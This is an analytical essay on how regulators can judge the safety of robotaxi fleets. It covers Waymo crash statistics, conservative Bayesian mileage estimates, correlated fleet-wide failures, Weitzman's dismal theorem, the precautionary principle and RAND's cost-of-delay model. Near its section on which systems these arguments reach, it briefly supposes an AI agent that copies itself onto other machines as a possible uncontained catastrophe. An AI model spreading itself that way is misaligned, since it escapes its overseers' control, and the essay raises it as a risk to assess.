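After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents. They then excluded those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, such as a parking-gate arm touching the car. That left 736 with usable descriptions. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the vehicle had been an ordinary car, and judged that 22% met that test or might have. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these crashes, over about 50 million miles.

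Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, a rate 68% lower (95% interval, 60% to 75%). Its injury crash rate was 81% lower. The study is a preprint, and its results depend on how the researchers read brief and sometimes redacted crash descriptions. But they counted doubtful cases against Waymo and found police involvement in only 68% of the crashes they classed as reportable, which suggests that their count of Waymo's crashes was too high.

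The results varied between cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) lists crash rates that were lower than human drivers' by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure comes from two crashes in about 560,000 miles. Its interval runs from nearly 90% fewer crashes than human drivers to almost four times as many, so a regulator in Austin can conclude very little from it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and, by its own figures, has had 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and no serious ones.

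In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' rate is 1.27, about a fifth as high. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of the difference. Much of the rest is probably due to location, since Teoh and colleagues' rate covers the whole urban area around San Francisco and Waymo's gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive.

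A sceptic could combine the less favourable figure from each source, setting Waymo's own injury rate of 0.67 per million miles against the IIHS human rate of 1.49 for all four cities. Waymo would still have 55% fewer injury crashes, though its advantage is smaller in this deliberately harsh comparison. A regulator who requires a fleet to be no worse than human drivers can therefore accept either benchmark, but one who requires it to be five or ten times safer has to decide which is right.

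### What sceptics object to

Sceptics can point to the 186 crashes Waymo reported in Los Angeles County between January and early October 2026. In 82 of them, the Waymo was standing still, according to the Los Angeles Times. Those 82 crashes still belong in the total because, as Koopman warns, a robotaxi that brakes unexpectedly can get rear-ended.

In the IIHS data, other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers' cars. This is somewhat reassuring, but there were only 13 such crashes, and the interval around the estimate includes zero reduction.

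Another objection is that many of the cars are empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. Nearly half the Waymo vehicles in the IIHS sample's 64 crashes had nobody inside. This must explain some of the fall in injuries, but not the 68% fall in crashes of every severity. It also cannot explain why Waymo's cars injured pedestrians 93% less often than the benchmark, since an empty car can hurt a pedestrian as badly as a full one.

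Sceptics also point out that the data include almost no driving in snow and exclude freeways. Only miles driven in snow and on freeways can answer this objection, and until Waymo has them, its record supports approval only for places like those it covers. It also doesn't support approval of other companies. They don't publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS could count crashes involving Cruise and Zoox but could not calculate their crash rates.

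Even the independent study relies on Waymo for mileage and descriptions of the crashes. The company publishes its crash list so that others can check it. Federal law requires it to report crashes, but it reports its mileage voluntarily. Teoh and colleagues want the federal agency to require monthly mileage from every company. They also want standard descriptions of damage, because reading each report by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

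Some critics think human driving is too low a standard, as Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues. Driving more miles can't resolve their objection, because it is about where to set the number.

The most serious statistical objection is that Waymo pools every version of its software, so its 271.3 million miles describe an average of past systems. Waymo correctly argues that dividing the record by version would leave too few miles in each part, but the problem remains. After a major update, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would need almost a month without a serious crash to show that the new version is no worse than human drivers, and about eight months to show that it is ten times safer. An update of this kind introduced the school-bus fault, and the resulting violations would have appeared in these statistics only if they had caused a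 crash.

### Adding what engineers already know

Bayesian inference takes into account what engineers knew about a car before it went on the road, all of which the rule of three leaves out. An assessor first assigns a probability to each possible failure rate (the prior), then revises those probabilities as the miles accumulate. The result is the probability that the fleet meets the threshold, which is what a regulator wants to know. The rule of three gives only the chance that a fleet at the threshold would have had such a good record.

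The weakness is the prior, because nobody can justify a probability for every possible rate, and when the data contain few or no deaths, an arbitrary choice of prior can decide the answer. Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others have therefore developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor makes only a few statements that evidence can support and then uses the least favourable prior consistent with them. Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied the method to driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) and extended it to changes of city and software in a 2020 paper.

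In their main example, engineers aim for a car a hundred times safer than human drivers, and before road testing the assessor is 90% confident that they have succeeded. Let θ be that confidence, ε the target rate and p the human death rate. With no deaths so far, the least favourable prior puts all of the 90% exactly at ε, and the other 10% just above p, where a dangerous car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n miles without a death, the probability that the car is no deadlier than human drivers is at least

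θe<sup>−εn</sup> / [θe<sup>−εn</sup> + (1 − θ)e<sup>−pn</sup>]

For 95% confidence, this works out at

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

which is 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. The odds that the car is good start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. A car as deadly as human drivers has a 47% chance of covering 69 million miles without a death, while one that meets the target has a 99% chance. A clean record therefore roughly doubles the odds.

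The assessor in this example had most of their confidence before the test began. If they start with only 10% confidence that the target is met, the requirement rises to 476 million miles. If they start at 50%, the requirement is about 273 million miles, almost the same as under the rule of three, and if they start at 95%, no test miles are required.

The method therefore depends on how well the prior is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by ordinary methods, and on how often similar systems with similar checks have proved free of faults. A guard that stops the car might eventually have such a history, but learned driving software has none, so a regulator assessing a new company's fleet would have little basis for claiming 90%.

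The prior also limits what testing can prove. If the assessor has no stated grounds for believing that the car is more than a hundred times safer than human drivers, no number of clean miles will support the claim that it is.

A single death can remove most of the advantage. The assessor also has to state the lowest rate that any car could achieve, which nobody can measure. Zhao and colleagues set it at one death in 10<sup>15</sup> miles. Once someone has died, the least favourable prior puts the 90% on that nearly perfect car, because a death is strong evidence against it. Given Waymo's two fatal crashes and the human baseline of 2.2 per 100 million miles, the method would require about 1.6 billion miles to show that the fleet is no deadlier than human drivers, while the ordinary calculation requires about 286 million. If the assessor set the lowest possible rate at one in 10 billion miles,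 the method would require about 530 million miles, a third as many.

Missing detail in the records can cause the opposite error. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to override a car's planned movement. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. If the log shows four failures in 50,000 decisions but not which kind they were, an assessor who tries to allow for the missing detail cautiously can still be too confident in the monitor.

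An updated car can need more test miles than the original did, even if the assessor is fairly confident that it is at least as safe. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough in the main example, and the company replaces it with version B. If the assessor is certain that B is at least as safe as A, B needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, B needs about 19 million miles, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million.

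This happens because the assessor was 90% confident that A met the target, but believes only that B is probably no worse than A. Beyond a certain point, more clean miles by A even increase the miles B must drive, because they make it more likely that A was exceptionally safe but do nothing to rule out that the update made B much worse. The assessor could discard A's record and start again, but B would then qualify after 69 million miles only if the assessor had independent grounds for 90% confidence that B meets the target.

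## Allowing for worst cases that nobody has listed

A fleet's crash record shows how often it has ordinary crashes, but can't reveal failures too rare to have happened yet, even ones that would do more harm than all the ordinary crashes combined.

### Two fleets with the same record

Suppose the example fleet has 2,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year. Fleet A has 5 serious crashes a year, compared with the 21 that human drivers would have over the same distance. Fleet B also has 5 in an ordinary year, but every year it has a 1 in 50 chance of a software failure that makes all its moving cars crash at once. If half the cars are on the road, the failure causes 1,000 serious crashes. That adds an average of 1,000/50 = 20 crashes a year, so Fleet B averages 25 a year and is more dangerous than human drivers.

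Fleet B has a 90% chance of going five years without such a failure. In that case, the regulator would see about 25 serious crashes in each fleet's record, where human drivers would have had 105, and would probably approve both fleets.

Fleet B's losses have a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large losses make up much of the average (80% of it here). Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) explain the idea in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* by comparing weight with wealth. Nobody weighs more than ten average adults, so one person hardly changes the total weight of a crowd, but one person can be richer than the poorest two billion combined. Ordinary crashes are like weight. If Fleet A's cars crash independently, the chance of 20 or more serious crashes in one year is about 1 in 3 million, but that figure doesn't hold if all the cars share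 a fault, because their crashes are then no longer independent.

Engineers who work on driverless cars often use "heavy tail" differently, to mean a huge number of hazards that are each rare but together are common. Each may cause only an ordinary crash.

### Why fixing faults one at a time stops helping

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) compares two cars that each encounter a dangerous surprise about once every million miles. Developers test each car for a billion miles and fix every fault they find.

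| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds that appear during the test | Practically all | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Hardly any surprises remain | 1.01 million |

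With 100,000 kinds, the developers would have to drive about 69 billion miles to halve the rate, which would take the example fleet almost 700 years. Even that estimate assumes every fix works. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman warns that retraining may fail to correct a fault, and cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo train its cars to stop for buses.

Many of these surprises are new combinations of familiar things. A car should stop at a stop sign and then drive on, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. But if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign around. Thirty features that can each be present or absent produce about a billion combinations, and *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post, points out that fixing one rare problem of this kind does not fix the others.

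Koopman's numbers are illustrative, and his slides put a question mark after the claim that real traffic has a heavy tail. Even if it does, the mileage evidence in the previous section is still valid. Together the surprises are common, so the fleet's overall crash rate already includes them, and a regulator can find the fleet safe enough without a list of the remaining kinds. Because there are many kinds and each is rare, patching them can make the company's cars only so much safer. Fleet B's problem is worse for the regulator because its largest source of harm has not yet caused a recorded crash.

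### When the whole fleet fails together

A bad update or an intrusion could cause a failure like Fleet B's. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lists CrowdStrike and SolarWinds among recent large-scale system failures. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of computers. Attackers hid their own code in routine updates from SolarWinds, a software company. A driverless fleet that receives its software over the air is vulnerable to both kinds of failure.

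The regulator should measure exposure to a fleet-wide failure in fleet-years rather than miles, because one bad update puts every car at risk together. If the fleet has operated for six years without such a failure, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the rate at 3/6 = 0.5 a year, or about one every two years. If each failure caused 1,000 serious crashes, the average could be up to 500 serious crashes a year. The true rate is probably far lower, but the record is too short to show that. Even ruling out a rate above one failure in 50 years, with the same confidence, would take 150 years without a failure.

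A bigger fleet would not lower the bound any faster. Ten times as many cars would drive ten times as many miles each year, but the fleet would still gain only one fleet-year, and a failure could do ten times the damage. Counting updates instead of years doesn't help either. After 72 harmless monthly updates, the upper bound on the chance of failure is about 4% per update, which at twelve updates a year is again one failure every two years. Ten similar companies could pool their records and lower the bound to one failure per fleet every 20 years, but only if they manage updates and security equally well. The calculation is even weaker for intrusions, because an attacker chooses when they happen.

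Cars can also fail together because of their surroundings. Koopman mentions power cuts, hurricanes and earthquakes, any of which could confuse many robotaxis in the same hour. *Assured autonomy* (2025) argues more generally that safety in operation depends on how a system behaves when demand surges, sensors degrade and disruptions occur together. An average over quiet days provides little evidence of how a system behaves under such stress.

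### Estimating what nobody has seen

A developer can estimate how many surprises are still to come from how often new kinds keep appearing. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised the method while breaking German codes in the Second World War. If a log contains N surprises, and n₁ of them are the only one of their kind, then

probability that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ n₁/N

Suppose we remove one surprise from the log and compare it with the rest. It matches none of them if it is the only one of its kind, which is true of n₁ of the N surprises in the log. The next surprise should therefore be of a new kind with a probability of about n₁/N.

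In Koopman's example with 100 kinds, each appears about ten times during the test, so n₁, the number of kinds seen exactly once, is close to zero and almost nothing is left to find. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are of kinds seen only once, and the next surprise has a 99% chance of being a new kind. A company could therefore use its own log to find out which case applies to its cars.

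The Good-Turing estimate requires a consistent rule for which surprises count as the same kind. If engineers group all surprises involving pedestrians together, they will seldom see a new kind, but if they also separate them by the weather and the person's clothing, almost every surprise will be new. The estimate also assumes that the cars and their surroundings stay the same, so a major update makes it less reliable. It measures how often new kinds will appear but not how serious they will be, and the next one could be anything from an odd traffic cone to a failure that disables the fleet.

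Under the international standard ISO 21448, developers look for hazards that nobody has listed. The standard covers "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that can arise even when nothing in the car is broken. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), developers classify driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then generate and test new ones to shrink the set that is both unknown and hazardous. Koopman's team found such a hazard in an early perception system, which had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data had apparently left out rain and construction zones, where people often wear yellow.

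The search works best for a narrow function. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) gives the example of automatic emergency braking. Engineers use field data to estimate how often rear-end collisions would happen without it, and can then test and improve the system until the remaining risk is acceptable. For a car that drives itself everywhere in a city, the scenarios have to cover the whole operating domain and foreseeable misuse. The standard suggests 16 methods for judging the remaining risk but doesn't give the number of hazardous scenarios or their probabilities, so developers have to estimate both despite being unsure of them.

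*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if hazards have a heavy tail, finding enough of them before release may cost too much. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, therefore requires companies to keep looking for hazards after release. This is a reasonable way to find hazards that first show up as near misses or single crashes, but it doesn't protect against a failure that hits the whole fleet the first time it occurs.

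### Reducing the harm from an unlisted failure

The remaining tools can work even if nobody has thought of the failure in advance.

An extra safety margin like Koopman's factor of ten would lower Fleet B's yearly total only from 25 to 20.5, because it would cut ordinary crashes from 5 to 0.5 and leave the rest unchanged. A physical margin, such as a lower speed, does more, although it makes journeys slower. A car travelling at 20 miles an hour has less than half the energy of the same car at 30, so a collision will usually do less harm whether the cause is a software fault, an attack or an icy road.

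Restricting a fleet to a narrower operating domain, such as dry city streets, avoids black ice, unlit farm tracks and other rural or winter hazards, including ones that nobody has listed. But the car has to recognise when it is leaving that domain. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that human drivers used to do this. Developers also have to describe the domain correctly, and Koopman gives the example of a company that discovers that it sometimes rains in the desert. A narrower domain also doesn't prevent failures within it, such as a bad update that causes crashes on dry city streets.

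An independent guard acts whenever the car leaves conditions that engineers know to be safe, so it doesn't need a list of possible causes of failure. In Koopman's version, engineers keep the check simple by using a region smaller than the true safe one. A guard could share the main system's blind spots, and it could also fail along with the main system if the company updated both together.

Remote assistants are a human form of guard, but they can help only if the car alerts them. It may not do so in an unfamiliar situation, where machine-learning models tend to be overconfident. Assistants can also be overwhelmed. If a power cut leaves 1,000 cars needing help and each takes one of 50 assistants two minutes, helping them all takes 40 minutes.

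The company can limit how many cars one failure can reach. Suppose it divides the fleet into groups of 64 cars, each group with its own update schedule and access keys. If half the cars in a group are on the road, a failure confined to that group would cause at most 32 serious crashes. After six years without a failure in any group, the upper bound on the failure rate across the fleet would still be one every two years, but such failures would now add at most 16 serious crashes a year. Adding the 5 ordinary crashes gives 21, the same as for human drivers. Six years without such a failure would therefore be just enough to show that the fleet was no worse than human drivers, even allowing for the failure nobody had seen.

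This works only if the groups are separate, and a shared map service or a flaw in a chip that every car uses could still make them fail together. With separate groups, an urgent safety fix would also take longer to reach the last one. Even so, a limit on loss is the best of these tools for a fleet-wide failure, because the regulator can check it by examining how the fleet is organised, without knowing what might go wrong or how often.

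### Weitzman's dismal theorem

All these calculations still multiply a probability by a loss. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that for some catastrophes the result depends almost entirely on things nobody knows. His example in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) is extreme global warming, and he measures disaster by how much it reduces consumption, which is roughly what people have to live on.

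His argument begins with estimation error. If outcomes follow a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, an outcome six standard deviations below the mean has a probability of about 1 in a billion. If the standard deviation is instead estimated from ten observations, allowing for the error in that estimate raises the probability to roughly 1 in 10,000. More observations lower this probability, but the tail is always fatter than that of the normal distribution.

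The next step is that people value an extra unit of consumption more as they become poorer. As the scale of a disaster, s, increases, its probability falls as a power of s, while the value of an extra unit rises exponentially. Each possible scale therefore contributes something like

e<sup>as</sup> / s<sup>m</sup>

to the average, where a is positive and m increases with the amount of data. With a = 1 and m = 20, this is about 2 in 10 million billion when s is 10, but about 2,700 when s is 100. More data raises m and moves the explosion further out, but never prevents it. The dismal theorem is that the amount people should give up today for one more guaranteed unit of future consumption then has no upper limit.

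A society can lose no more than everything it has, so real losses are bounded. Weitzman recognised that a bound makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends on where someone puts the bound. In his model, it depends on how highly a society values its own survival. If that value is 1,000 times yearly consumption, people should give up about 83% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. If it is 100 times, the same formula gives 33%. Nobody knows which multiple is right. The only solution Weitzman accepts is strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage.

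In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) objects that the theorem needs more than a fat tail. In his simplified version, the probability density of very low consumption c falls as c<sup>k</sup>, and α measures how strongly people dislike risk. Average welfare is finite if k + 2 is greater than α. For example, it is finite when k = 1.5 and α = 2.5, but infinite when k = 1 and α = 3.5.

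He also finds the assumed dislike of ruin unrealistic. If deflecting an asteroid cost $10 trillion, people would have to pay it under Weitzman's original welfare function, however small the chance of a collision. The theorem also doesn't include any policy, and if nothing could prevent the worst outcome, its size would be no reason to choose one policy over another.

Nordhaus suggests a more practical test of whether the extreme tail matters. To decide how far from a fault line people may build, an engineer plans for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then repeats the calculation for 1,000 years, 10,000 and so on. The tail doesn't matter much if the safe distance settles at about 100 metres, but the decision depends on it if the distance keeps growing to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres.

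For the example fleet, the average settles at a finite value. Once a failure is assumed to hit every car, a failure ten times rarer can do little more damage, so it adds only about a tenth as much to the average. But even a bounded tail can raise the average a great deal. In a reply to *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a reader caps an imaginary insurer's loss at $10 billion and finds that the expected loss becomes finite but is still about 300 times what more frequent events would suggest. Nordhaus's objections refute the claim that averages always break down, but they don't justify leaving Fleet B's rare failure out of the average. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technical details.

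### The precautionary principle of Taleb and colleagues

Taleb and colleagues would stop calculating averages when an action could cause ruin, by which they mean irreversible harm to a whole society or to life on Earth. They would ban such an action unless its proponents could show with near certainty that it was safe.

One argument for strict precaution against ruin is that small risks accumulate. A society that takes a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin 10,000 times has a 63% chance of being ruined, and after 50,000 times ruin is almost certain. Proponents also treat the cost of ruin as infinite because ruin is permanent, so any chance of it, however small, outweighs every finite benefit. They also argue that society cannot learn from experience, because the first evidence would be the ruin itself.

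"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)" limits the precautionary principle to harm that has a fat tail and can spread through a whole system. Fat-tailed harm that stays local calls for rigorous risk management instead. The paper therefore supports allowing small amounts of nuclear power, since an accident would do local damage, but severely restricting genetically modified crops, which can spread and interbreed with wild plants.

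The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that stronger versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, because doing nothing also creates risks. A regulator who had to avoid any possible harm could neither approve a driverless fleet nor leave the roads to human drivers.

Taleb and colleagues call Sunstein's objection the paralysis fallacy and answer that everyday risks such as crossing the road don't threaten humanity. Their narrower rule escapes the objection when only one option could lead to ruin, but not when both could. If releasing a technology might cause a global disaster and withholding it might leave people exposed to another, both options have an infinite expected loss, and the regulator still has to compare probabilities. The claim that ruin becomes certain also assumes that the risk doesn't shrink. If the risk starts at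 1 in 10,000 and halves with each exposure, the total probability of ruin never exceeds 1 in 5,000.

People also disagree about which technologies qualify. Weitzman thought that genetically modified crops were much less worrying than climate change. He reasoned that countless mutations have already occurred in nature, so artificial genes are unlikely to overrun wild plants. Taleb and colleagues reject that comparison because engineers change organisms faster than natural selection can weed out mistakes. Both worry about extreme risks, but they disagree about whether harm from these crops could spread without limit.

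### Which systems these arguments reach

Neither argument justifies banning a driverless fleet that operates in only one city. Taleb and colleagues treat road deaths as thin-tailed because one person's fatal mistake doesn't make others repeat it. Driverless cars that share software may all make the same mistake, so the fleet's losses are fat-tailed, but the damage is still local and the city can recover. The regulator should therefore include fleet-wide failures when estimating average harm, and limit how many cars one failure can affect.

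An algorithm that reads medical scans belongs in the same group. After a bad update, it might miss the same kind of tumour in every hospital that uses it. Those errors could kill many people, but no more than the number of patients scanned before someone notices. Hospitals can lower that number by having doctors recheck a sample of scans each week.

Scale can change the answer. Suppose one company's software drove nearly all American cars, and a bad update reached 30 million of them while they were moving. If 1 in 100 had a fatal crash, at least 300,000 people would die, about eight years' worth of road deaths at the present rate. The precautionary principle still wouldn't apply, because the country would survive. But Weitzman's warning would apply, since the decision would depend heavily on a probability that couldn't be established from crash records. Separating the cars into groups would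 then be worth a great deal of delay and expense.

Both arguments apply most strongly to a system whose harm could spread beyond any limit its developers can justify. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among possible global catastrophes, although he considered climate change more worrying. An AI agent that could copy itself onto other machines, or act through many connected systems, might fit that description. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend resilience, the ability to recover and adapt after a failure, for new technologies where people can accept some failures while they learn. They say developers cannot apply this approach directly where the harm would be existential or irreversible, though the same techniques could still give early warning. For such an agent, a regulator would first need to know whether anything outside the agent's control limits how far a failure could spread.

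## Estimating the cost of not deploying

The cost of waiting is the harm that continues, and the benefit people lose, while an authority withholds a system that would have helped. For the harm, a regulator can multiply four quantities:

cost of waiting = H × s × r × T

H is the harm per year without the system, s is the share of use the system would replace, r is the proportion by which it would reduce harm on that share, and T is the delay in years.

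Suppose people in the regulator's city drive 1 billion miles a year and have 210 serious crashes. The example fleet would replace a tenth of that driving. If it has half the human crash rate (r = 0.5), a year of waiting results in 210 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 10.5, or about 10, additional serious crashes. If the fleet is more dangerous than human drivers, r is negative and waiting prevents crashes.

Multiplying by T assumes that every year of delay leads to the same number of additional crashes, but most fleets start small and grow. Suppose the fleet would drive 100 million miles in its first year, add 100 million each year until it reached 500 million in its fifth, and then stay at that size. It would prevent 10.5 serious crashes in its first year and 52.5 a year from the fifth year on. If the regulator delays the launch by a year and the fleet then grows on the same schedule, it prevents 52.5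 fewer serious crashes over ten years, because the city loses a year of the full-sized fleet. The loss is smaller if the company can catch up by growing the fleet faster.

### RAND's model of early and late release

The best-known estimate of the cost of waiting is *The Enemy of Good*, a national study that Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND published in 2017. It compares letting consumers buy driverless cars once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Across 500 scenarios, early release saved more lives in the near term in most cases and in the long term in all of them, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). The long-term difference was often more than half a million lives, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands”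 of lives* (2017).

Each of the 500 scenarios rests on assumptions supplied by the user, so they are not 500 pieces of evidence. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) explains that the model doesn't predict how fast people will adopt driverless cars or how fast the cars will improve. The user enters those figures, along with the growth of traffic, the safety of ordinary cars, how far owners can upgrade older driverless cars, and how much extra travel the technology causes. The model then calculates the number of deaths.

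RAND illustrates the method with two scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of all miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, the cars go on sale only in 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and reach 80% of miles in 30 years. They save 580,000 lives, so waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths.

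A simplified calculation shows where the difference comes from. The assumptions are that 37,000 people would die on the roads each year if humans did all the driving, about the 2016 figure, and that the adoption and safety of autonomous vehicles both rise at a constant rate until they level off. Early release saves 777,000 lives by 2070, and waiting saves 400,000. Both totals are lower than RAND's, whose scenarios include growing traffic, but early release still saves almost twice as many lives as waiting.

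The rows of the table differ in the assumed year in which cars would become 90% safer if nobody could buy them. Cars on sale reach that level by 2035, except in the first row, where they reach it by 2025.

| Year cars become 90% safer without being on sale | Lives saved by early release | Lives saved by waiting | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 797,000 | 799,000 | About zero |
| 2035 | 777,000 | 533,000 | 244,000 |
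| 2040 | 777,000 | 400,000 | 377,000 |
| Never | 777,000 | 0 | 777,000 |

The first row resembles the scenario most favorable to waiting in *The Enemy of Good*, where deaths are about equal under the two policies. Kalra and Groves thought such fast improvement was implausible without widespread deployment, because the software learns from driving in varied conditions. The largest losses they estimate from waiting therefore depend on the claim that a strict rule would delay the cars for a long time.

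These estimates depend much more on how early people start adopting the cars than on how much faster the cars improve once they are on sale. In the 2040 row, if the cars released early also took until 2040 to become 90% safer, they would still save 760,000 lives. Most of the gap between releasing early and waiting comes from the early cars' twenty-year head start in adoption. If cars first released in 2040 took only 10 years to account for 80% of miles driven, waiting would lead to 111,000 additional deaths instead of 377,000.

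Waymo's record has weakened the claim that big safety improvements need widespread deployment. Its cars became much safer than human drivers, at least on the streets where they operate, while the company had only a few thousand of them. This weakens the case for selling a car to everyone when it is only 10% safer than a human driver. It doesn't justify keeping such cars in the laboratory, though, because Waymo's cars needed public roads to improve that much.

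Said (2017), in *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, notes that the model also leaves out terrorists hacking the cars. Leaving out such a failure can reverse the result. Fleet B from the previous section would prevent 16 serious crashes in an ordinary year, but when the average includes its rare fleet-wide failure, deploying it would add 4 a year.

Public backlash is also missing. Groves told Said that if people weren't ready for deaths involving driverless cars, the technology might go "on ice for 20 years". In the simplified calculation, suppose sales begin in 2020, stop in 2025 after a notorious crash, and restart from nothing in 2045. The cars would save 280,000 lives by 2070, fewer than if the country had waited until 2040. Early release would still save more lives on average than waiting until 2040 unless the chance of such a backlash was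 above 76%, or above 49% if the alternative was waiting until 2035. Both figures assume that waiting removes the risk of a backlash, which favours waiting.

Kalra and Groves recommended a middle ground between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was then president of Nuro, a robotics company developing driverless vehicles, and states that he had no influence on the work. Anyone can check the arithmetic, so it matters more whether the inputs are realistic.

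### The public argument over robotaxis

*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) considers the argument that anything that slows automation harms the people who die in the meantime, and answers that the safety benefits were still speculative. Waymo's safety record has since made that answer harder to defend.

In a *New York Times* article in December 2025, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin argued for deploying driverless cars quickly. In an interview that month, Connecticut Public's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025), he said driverless cars could eliminate crashes as a leading cause of death in the United States. He added that partial adoption might bring outsized benefits, such as 40% fewer deaths with 30% of cars automated. He introduced those figures with "let's make up a number", so they are not a forecast.

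Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that people are dying because a double standard is slowing the adoption of autonomous cars. His example is the power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when many Waymo cars stopped at dark intersections. The stranded cars made the news although none crashed. He writes that about 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes involving human drivers. The federal estimate for 2025 works out to 100 a day, but the difference hardly affects his point.

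Reason's *The War on Self-Driving Cars Will Kill People* says that politicians who delay the cars have "blood on their hands". That charge assumes that failing to prevent a death is as bad as causing one, which is a separate moral question. The economist Veronique de Rugy also argues in the Los Angeles Times that delay prolongs reliance on a deadly technology, but she concedes that serious crashes are few and that the data cover only mapped city streets.

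American driving kills a hundred people a day, but no city council's decision covers all of that driving. Waymo drives 4 million miles a week, about 0.006% of the national total. At the average American death rate, that much driving would result in two or three deaths a year, so the present fleet can't be saving more than a handful of lives annually.

The bill that Washington, D.C., rejected would have allowed 200 cars per company. If each car drove 50,000 miles a year, as in the example fleet, human drivers covering the same distance as one company's cars would have about two serious crashes a year, assuming Washington's crash rate matched Waymo's benchmark. Preventing those crashes would be worthwhile, but the number is far smaller than the national toll.

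Delay could do much more harm if it also slows later growth. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* cites a forecast from S&P Global Mobility that autonomous vehicles will make up 0.5% of the American light-vehicle market in 2035, or about 85,000 vehicles. If each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover a distance over which human driving now results in about 47 deaths. Anyone who claims that refusing robotaxis today will lead to tens of thousands of deaths therefore needs a forecast of much faster adoption, and a reason to think that refusing them now would delay it.

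### What critics say about deaths

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, objects that nobody has shown that the cars reduce deaths. When he wrote in January, Waymo had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, pointed out that this was one for every 64 million miles, compared with one for about every 80 million for average American drivers. By the end of June, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no more fatal crashes, so its rate had fallen to one for every 136 million, below the human average. The death in Dallas in August would raise it to roughly one per 100 million. A rate that changes this much with each new death cannot support a firm claim by either side. Koopman estimates in Zipper's article that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles, and in The New Republic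 that it would take a billion.

The regulator can avoid overstating the evidence by giving a range for each kind of harm that waiting might cause. Suppose a fleet with Waymo's record would drive 100 million miles a year in place of human drivers. Based on the intervals worked out earlier, delaying it for a year would result in 18 to 21 more serious crashes. The effect on fatal crashes would be somewhere between 2 more and 0.4 fewer. Zipper is right that the benefit in lives is unproven, but the regulator should also count the serious injuries that waiting would allow, and the evidence for those is strong.

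Some critics look instead for an effect in city-wide figures. The New Republic reports that San Francisco had 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, despite its many Waymo cars. If those cars had replaced 2% of the city's driving and cut injuries on that share by 82%, they would have prevented about 48 injuries a year. Chance typically moves a yearly count of 2,900 up or down by about 54, so the city's total would look much the same whether or not the cars were helping.

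### Extra travel and empty cars

The formula also goes wrong if the fleet drives many miles that nobody would otherwise have driven. Let d be the fleet's crash rate per mile as a fraction of the human rate, and u the share of its miles that replace human driving. Then

reduction in crashes per fleet mile, as a fraction of the human rate = u − d

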